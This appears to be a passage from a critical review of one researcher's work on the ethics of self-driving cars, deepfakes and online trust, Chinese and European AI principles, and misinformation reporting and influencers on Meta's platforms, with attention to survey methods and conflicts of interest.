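The commission's principle suggests that a pedestrian's offence sometimes matters, since a person who runs out in front of a car has helped to create the danger. If the car can avoid her only by hitting someone on the pavement, it should stay on the road. But suppose she crosses on red at a walking pace, in plain view, with enough time for a working car to stop easily. If the brakes fail, the danger comes from the car, and her offence has little to do with it. Treating everyone who crosses on red as having given up protection would punish with death an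 offence that usually brings a small fine.

Breaking a traffic law is different from causing a danger, and *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) treated the two separately in a survey. One attribute recorded whether a person had broken traffic law, and another recorded how far the person had caused the risky situation. A car can often detect from the traffic signal that someone has broken the law, but it is much harder to judge in a fraction of a second how far they caused the danger, especially if the person is a child or stepped off the pavement to get around an obstacle.

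### Does the rule cover every case?

Etienne claimed that his approach could deal with every scenario in the literature on self-driving cars, but roles alone can't settle all of them. If a car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, everyone has the same role, so the rule needs another way to decide, such as the number of people, a preference for staying on course, or chance. Using numbers to break ties would bring counting back into many of the cases that the Moral Machine made famous, though it wouldn't make the rule utilitarian, because numbers would matter only when nobody's rights had priority.

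A different difficulty arises in a well-known puzzle where a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, but aiming at him penalises him for being careful. The riders' roles are again the same, and both obvious ways to choose seem unfair to somebody.

Real accidents also involve probabilities. If pedestrians had absolute priority over passengers, a car would have to take a path certain to kill its passenger in order to spare a pedestrian a one-in-a-million risk. Hardly anyone would accept that, and a rule that strict would forbid driving, because every trip puts pedestrians at some risk. A workable rule needs a threshold of risk above which the pedestrian has priority, and the idea of a role doesn't provide one.

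In 2025 Cecchini and Dubljević wrote in *Moral Complexity in Traffic* that the field still lacked a comprehensive framework for combining several ethical considerations and checking whether they were consistent. They were developing a model for evaluating the agent's character, the nature of the deed and its consequences. The 2026 study *Goodness behind a wheel* applied the model to low-stakes traffic, where driving style, obedience to rules and the distribution of risk often conflict. A rule for unavoidable accidents doesn't determine how much room a car should leave a cyclist, a decision it makes many times a day. Etienne's claim of full coverage is therefore too strong, even if his rule gives good answers to the standard dilemmas.

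The rule also seems to conflict with his 2020 position that autonomous systems shouldn't make ethical decisions at all. The two are consistent if the legislator makes the decision and the car only carries it out. Evans and colleagues described their own system in similar terms, saying that the car acts on the principle its designers chose rather than comparing principles itself. People can then hold the legislator to account for the rule, which restores the chain of responsibility that Etienne had thought broken. This solution works less well when the rule requires judgement, because a car that has to work out who caused a danger is making part of the moral decision itself. Etienne therefore has a reason to prefer a crude rule with few roles over a more sensitive one.

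### AI and the dilemmas of Covid-19

Etienne gave AI a more positive role in "Solving moral dilemmas with AI", a 2022 article in *Law, Innovation and Technology*. He argued that AI could help people address the social implications of the Covid-19 crisis. He also thought it could strengthen human responsibility for the higher-order choices he called "meta-dilemmas".

This differs from asking a machine to choose a victim. Suppose a hospital has ten ventilators and expects fourteen patients to need one. A program could rank the patients and select four to leave untreated. Or it could forecast the shortage a week ahead, giving the hospital time to borrow four more ventilators. The forecast removes the dilemma and gives the managers more responsibility, because they can no longer say they didn't see the shortage coming.

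Helping people in this way is compatible with Etienne's attack on the Moral Machine, which concerned the use of uninformed opinions to automate moral choices. But it suggests that AI can be useful in a moral dilemma, which his earlier work can seem to deny. A program meant to help may still end up deciding, because tired doctors may follow its recommendation without checking it. A program that needs data on people's movements to prevent infections also creates a new conflict between preventing infections and protecting privacy. Etienne had wanted the debate about self-driving cars to take threats to privacy more seriously.

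### Whether surveys change what they measure

In 2024 Etienne returned to public opinion with the philosopher Florian Cova. Their experiments examined whether asking people about self-driving cars can change what they think of them. In *The more they think, the less they want*, Etienne and Cova (2024) concluded that studying attitudes to the cars could also help to shape those attitudes, and that thinking more about the cars was associated with wanting them less.

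People may become less favourable to self-driving cars after a survey for two reasons. They may start with a vague liking for a new technology and find doubts once they think about it properly, in which case their later answer is the better one. Or the survey may distort their opinion by making them dwell on fatal crashes, which are rare, and forget the safer streets. To test which is happening, an experimenter could have one group think about crashes and another spend just as long on the benefits, such as mobility for people who can't drive. If both groups become less favourable, reflection is the more likely cause.

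Researchers can easily check whether dilemmas affect their own survey results by asking a random half of the participants how much they want a self-driving car before showing them any dilemmas, and asking the other half afterwards. If the averages are, say, 60 and 52 out of 100, the dilemmas lowered the result by about 8 points. A second questionnaire a month later would show whether the change lasts. An effect that fades within an hour is a nuisance for researchers, but a lasting one would matter for a project like the Moral Machine, which showed crash dilemmas to millions of people.

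An effect of this kind would make a single figure for the share of people who want a self-driving car unreliable. A comparison between two groups who saw the same dilemmas is more reliable, because a shift that affects both equally cancels out. The fall from 59 to 21 that Bonnefon and his colleagues found could therefore be real even if both numbers are too low. The Moral Machine's rankings of victims are also less likely to be affected, since a person can lose interest in owning a self-driving car and still prefer that it spare a child.

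Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) also compared two ways of estimating people's preferences. Their paper, *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, reports two experiments on whether people accept ethical decisions by AI and whether they have an unjustifiable fear of the technology.

Evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about self-driving cars want them less. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reported a Washington State University study in which people who knew more about the cars were less likely to see them as useful. *Knowledge as a key determinant of public support for autonomous vehicles*, from 2024, also linked support to knowledge. It measured how much people thought they knew and how well they answered ten questions, and it asked about their support when they, their relatives or friends, or strangers would be exposed to the cars. Neither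 study directly tests Etienne and Cova's conclusion. People who already like the cars may read more about them, so a difference between informed and uninformed people doesn't show whether thinking harder would change a person's view.

Public opinion can also improve while individual surveys lower it, because far more people experience the cars or see news about them than answer any questionnaire. Ipsos' *Your Next Car Might Drive Better Than You* reported in 2026 that trust in autonomous driving was slowly growing, although 55% of consumers thought cars already had too much technology.

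Researchers have continued to turn survey answers into rules for cars. Gros and colleagues gave 89 Dutch university students 24 scenarios each, with a choice between two actions by the car and a status quo option. They used the answers to calculate weights for six attributes, including physical harm, legality and whether a person had already had the chance to live a full life. Their model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly. They described the students as "moral representatives of society" but acknowledged that a Dutch university sample limits how far the results apply elsewhere. They also proposed to keep updating the weights with input from stakeholders. If answering such questions changes people's views, some later updates could reflect the influence of earlier surveys.

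## Research at Facebook and Meta on trust, misinformation and influence

Etienne criticised the Moral Machine and the car industry as an outsider, but when he began studying social media, he was working for the company that owned the platforms. His studies of misinformation and influencers use internal records from Facebook and Instagram, while his papers on deepfakes and national ethics guidelines draw on public sources.

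### Deepfakes and trust

In *The future of online trust (and why Deepfake is advancing it)* (2021), Etienne argued that deepfakes would not leave people unable to trust anything online, as many writers feared, and might even benefit online trust.

His argument depends on distinguishing trust from expectation. Rational choice theory, which models people as calculating their own interests, treats trust as a prediction that someone will find it worthwhile to behave well. Etienne thinks this describes only expectation. For example, a patient who follows a new doctor's advice has seen a white coat and a full waiting room, and predicts competent treatment from these signs. In his view, trust is clearest when it goes against the evidence, as when someone believes a friend's plea of innocence although everything points to guilt.

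He calls the patient's way of thinking instrumental rationality, in which a person uses information to form expectations and serve private interests. In social rationality, a person chooses to be vulnerable to someone else to build a relationship they value for its own sake. The distinction is useful but less sharp than he makes it, because a patient whose doctor lied to her would feel betrayed as well as surprised.

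Etienne then disputed the case against deepfakes, denying that they were a uniquely powerful means of manipulation. He pointed out that orators in ancient Greece already sold the art of persuasion and that much disinformation consists of real photographs taken out of context. He thought deepfakes might even be easier to counter, because whether a politician gave a certain speech is a question of fact. This argument holds for public speeches, but a fake recording of a private phone call is much harder to disprove.

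Later research gives him some support on persuasion. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found the evidence inconclusive on whether deepfakes persuade people more than other false content. But many of the experiments couldn't have shown a difference, because they didn't compare deepfakes with anything else, such as a false text. The review covers only papers published by April 2024, and the technology has improved since.

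Etienne also thought deepfakes threatened privacy more than elections. He cited a 2019 report by the company Deeptrace, which analysed about 15,000 deepfakes and found that 96% were pornographic, mostly showing celebrities who had not consented. A second report described a Telegram bot that had produced fake nude pictures of about 700,000 women. He contrasted these real victims with the hypothetical harm to elections. This is the best part of the paper and a fair criticism of Facebook, Google and Microsoft, which had concentrated on detecting synthetic videos. But the number of videos doesn't measure the harm they do, since a single fake that reaches millions of voters the day before an election could do a great deal of damage.

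Etienne also answered the claim that deepfakes will destroy online trust. He argued that trust in politicians was already low, since 81% of Americans thought members of Congress behaved unethically at least some of the time. He conceded that deepfakes posed a challenge to relying on the internet for accurate information, but he welcomed that challenge. People have learned that a photograph proves little by itself, and he expected them to learn the same about video and then look for journalists and influencers who stake their reputations on being right.

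Much of this disagreement is over the meaning of "trust". People who fear for online trust often mean what Etienne calls reliance, and he grants that deepfakes damage it. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, explains why this damage matters, using the example of a hacker who has added fake tumours to every scan in a batch except one. A radiologist happens to examine the genuine scan and correctly finds it clear. Matthews argues that the radiologist still doesn't know the patient is healthy, because he could so easily have picked a fake. Trusted intermediaries don't remove this problem, since a journalist also has to find out whether a video is genuine.

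People also do not necessarily doubt the right videos. Ching and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants could not tell deepfakes from real videos better than chance, yet overestimated their ability to do so. They also describe *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, which found that the most common deepfake-related misinformation was real footage labelled as fake. Etienne had foreseen that deepfakes would let people dismiss embarrassing recordings of themselves as fake, but he seems to have underestimated how often the public would do this for them.

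Fraud is a more direct problem for his proposal, because a network of trusted people works only if its members can tell who is speaking. Etienne made secure identification a condition and suggested blockchain records as one way to trace information to its source. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about 25 million US dollars after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The fraudsters exploited the kind of personal relationship that Etienne wanted people to rely on.

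His public position on generative AI has since shifted. In the 2021 paper, he acknowledged that GPT-3, an early OpenAI text generator, could write deceptive articles, but argued that fears of deepfake disinformation had no solid basis. In his 2024 keynote to marketers, he warned that deepfakes could manipulate public opinion. The warning is compatible with his earlier position, since he had already accepted that deepfakes could exploit existing distrust, but it is much closer to the view he set out to refute.

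### Chinese and European principles

Fung and Etienne compared two sets of AI ethics principles from 2019, one Chinese and one European. Their comparison challenged earlier surveys, which had found that AI ethics guidelines from around the world were converging on the same principles.

Both documents call for fairness, for example, but the European one addresses discrimination based on gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese one calls on developers to help upgrade all industries, reduce regional disparities and prevent data monopolies. A hiring program that rejected qualified women would fail the European standard. A program available only in Shanghai would do little to reduce regional disparities, even if it treated every user alike.

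Fung and Etienne attributed such differences to culture. They traced the Chinese principles to Confucian ideas of virtuous government and the European ones to the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarianism. They also used culture to explain why the Chinese principles leave the state free to see personal data, and wrote that Chinese citizens readily accept this. Their evidence is surveys showing high trust in the government, but people under an authoritarian government may be reluctant to criticise it to an interviewer.

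Some of their examples also count against the cultural explanation. Japan has a Confucian heritage too, yet its people have little trust in their government and are fairly optimistic about AI. According to a study they cite, 51% of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies.

The sample of two documents in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022) is also small. The paper lists three comprehensive sets of AI principles with Chinese government backing, but Fung and Etienne analysed only one of them.

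Legislation has since blurred the contrast. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers state bodies as well as companies, although it gives officials wide discretion to use data for their duties. Fung and Etienne had predicted that China would not impose broad AI rules before serious harms appeared. That was a good forecast, since China regulated one application at a time, with rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and for deepfakes and generative AI in 2023. These rules are binding, however, so China has been stricter than the gentle wording of the 2019 principles suggested. The EU passed a general AI Act in 2024 but exempted military and national security uses, which weakens the idea that Europe protects people from the state as firmly as from companies.

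The paper ends by recommending that countries adopt both sets of principles, because their values are "universal in their core". This seems to conflict with the privacy example, because a government can't have full access to its citizens' data under one set of principles and respect limits on that access under the other.

### What users report as false news

In June 2020 Facebook and Instagram users filed hundreds of millions of reports under the label "false news". Experts often considered such reports too unreliable to help fact-checkers much. Etienne and Çelebi wanted to find out what people were reporting and why.

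The two researchers extracted 97.4 million reports from France, the United Kingdom and the United States and drew a random sample of 11,463 items, balanced by the reporting users' country, gender and age. After they dropped posts that users had since removed or that were in other languages, 8,975 were left, about 1,500 for each platform in each country. They sorted them all themselves, checking whether each post contained a claim that might be false, not whether the claim was false. If any part of a post was open to dispute, they assumed the user had reported the post for that reason.

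The American Instagram sample contained 86 posts with obviously false claims, the British one 40 and the French one 4. In France, 58% of the reported Instagram posts were spam, scams or fake offers. French users reported about as many different posts per thousand users as the others did, so Etienne and Çelebi concluded that less misinformation was circulating in France. This is plausible, but the sample would not include falsehoods that nobody noticed.

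Doctored posts were made with simple photo and video editing, not deepfakes. At least for the summer of 2020, this fits the argument Etienne made the year before the preprint. One technique seemed new to the researchers, a joking tone they called "the excuse of casualness". A meme alludes to a well-known hoax without stating it, which helps the hoax spread and gives moderators little to act on.

They also inferred four motives for reporting. Some users wanted moderators to deal with false news. Others apparently wanted to annoy the person who had posted, since many of the reported items were gym selfies or pictures of happy couples, which make no claim. A third group had seen something else objectionable, such as nudity or a scam, and chosen the wrong label. The rest wanted to draw attention to a troubling situation, for instance by reporting a post that accused a named man of assault. In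 that case, the researchers couldn't tell whether the user who reported it sided with the accuser or the accused.

Fact-checkers had confirmed only 7% of the sampled posts as false news, so by the usual measure 93% of the reporting was inaccurate. Etienne and Çelebi divided that 93% into posts with a disputable claim that fact-checkers had not confirmed as false (35% of all posts), posts that belonged with other moderators (20%), posts that were probably irrelevant (34%) and unclear posts (3%). They attributed 55% of the inaccuracy, the sum of the first two figures, to confusion about the rules rather than bad faith. But these percentages are shares of all posts, so the correct share of the inaccuracy is 55 out of 93, or about 59%.

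Etienne and Çelebi's decision to give reporters the benefit of the doubt matters much more than this slip. A user who reports a true article about vaccines because they dislike it counts as sincere, since the article contains a checkable claim. Etienne and Çelebi acknowledged that they couldn't know what reporters believed, and that their assumption probably inflated the number of credible reports. The 62% of posts they considered relevant to moderators is therefore an optimistic estimate.

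Other research supports the broader idea that ordinary users can help identify misinformation. The University of Exeter's *Social media comments can act as “quick warning signals” against misinformation* describes an experiment with true and false news posts on 47 topics. Accurate comments from other users helped participants spot the false posts, but misleading comments undermined their trust in correct information.

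Etienne and Çelebi also trained a program to sort reported Instagram posts. It never saw the posts themselves, only ten signals for each one, based on the labels users choose when they report something, such as "spam" or "hate speech". They measured its performance with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision, $P$, is the share of posts placed in a category that belong there, and recall, $R$, is the share of the category's posts that the program finds. A perfect score is 1. The program scored 0.56 at picking out disputable claims and 0.63 at picking out posts meant for other moderators. Results were better for each country's main problem, with 0.84 for misfiled posts in France and 0.72 for disputable claims in the United States.

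The French result is less impressive than it looks, because spam and scams alone made up 58% of the French sample. A program that called every post misfiled would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.58 and an F1 score of 0.73. The test set was also small, with about 450 posts across the three countries. The tested program might still be useful for its purpose of sending reports to the right team.

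A simpler proposal in the paper, to give more weight to users with a good record, may be more valuable. One Instagram user had filed 1,175 reports on 37 posts. Ten of those posts were in the sample, and fact-checkers had confirmed eight of them as misinformation. A platform that adopted this idea would have to watch for groups that build up a good record and then use it to silence opponents.

### Influencers and imitation

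The gym selfies and happy couples led Etienne to consider jealousy, a central subject of Girard's mimetic theory. In that theory, the effect of copying someone's desire depends on how close that person, the model, is to the imitator. The imitator can admire a remote model, like a film star, without competing, but may want the same thing as a colleague or neighbour, and admiration can then turn into rivalry. Instagram puts film stars and neighbours in the same feed, so it's a natural place to apply the theory.

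Etienne and Charton studied French, British and American influencers and about 2,400 of their posts. They defined influencers mainly by who follows them and what type of post they publish. They drew on Girard and Marshall McLuhan, the media theorist who argued that the form of a medium matters more than its content. In their account, influence develops through exchanges between a creator and a growing audience, rather than belonging to the influencer alone.

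Etienne and Charton found that an influencer's power over an audience depends on a kind of contract about what to post. Followers who come to a fitness coach for exercise videos, for example, expect more of them. But the researchers also observed that successful influencers change the type of content they post as their audiences grow. The coach has to keep the old followers while offering something to new ones who don't care about exercise. Using several kinds of feedback from followers, the researchers found that different breaches of the contract had different consequences.

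This is a sensible description of a real difficulty, but it does little to confirm Girard's theory. Followers who buy the same shoes as a coach may be imitating the coach, or they may have followed the coach because they already liked such shoes. Instagram's recommendations could also have brought like-minded people together. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to track the same people before and after they began to follow an account. A sample of established influencers may also be skewed toward success, because it leaves out people who changed their posts and lost their audience.

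In *Mimetic desire in platform capitalism*, Pomella (2026) applies Girard's theory to the platforms themselves and treats the algorithms that decide what users see as part of what produces desire. Pomella calls for empirical research on those algorithms, which Meta's own researchers would be well placed to do if the company let them publish the results.

### Independence and access to data

Etienne and Çelebi declared their employment at Meta as a conflict of interest and stated that the company had not influenced their work. Meta's internal review board approved both this research and the Instagram study.

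The researchers also released a data file, but withheld the pictures for privacy reasons. Outsiders can rerun the statistics, but can't check many of the labels, since the meaning of an Instagram post often depends on its picture. They also can't draw a new sample from the 97.4 million reports. These limits matter because the researchers who devised the categories also applied them. The researchers argued that the task needed specialists, which may be true, but independent specialists could have labelled part of the sample.

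In their paper's acknowledgements, Etienne and Çelebi thank Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and Jerome Pesenti, all senior figures in the company's AI research, for "their support in having this paper published". This suggests that publication needed support from senior managers. If so, readers see only the studies that managers were willing to release, and even an honest author can't correct for that selection. This paper's results weren't especially flattering to Meta, though, as Etienne and Çelebi reported that misinformation had become a serious problem on Instagram in the United States, not just on Facebook.

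The two papers without company data are easier to judge, because anyone can follow the reasoning. Meta lists Etienne's deepfake paper among its research publications. The paper concludes, among other things, that technology should not be a scapegoat for political distrust. That conclusion is convenient for a social media company, but it may still be right. The preprint of the comparison with China gives only the Hong Kong university as an affiliation, although Etienne was also working at Facebook. Readers would have wanted to know that, because the paper is about how far to protect personal data from companies. Etienne had also accused experts on self-driving cars of lacking neutrality.

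Outsiders may eventually be able to repeat some of this work. Since late 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. A team with this access could draw a new sample of French reports, have independent specialists label it, and check whether misinformation is still as rare there as Etienne and Çelebi found.
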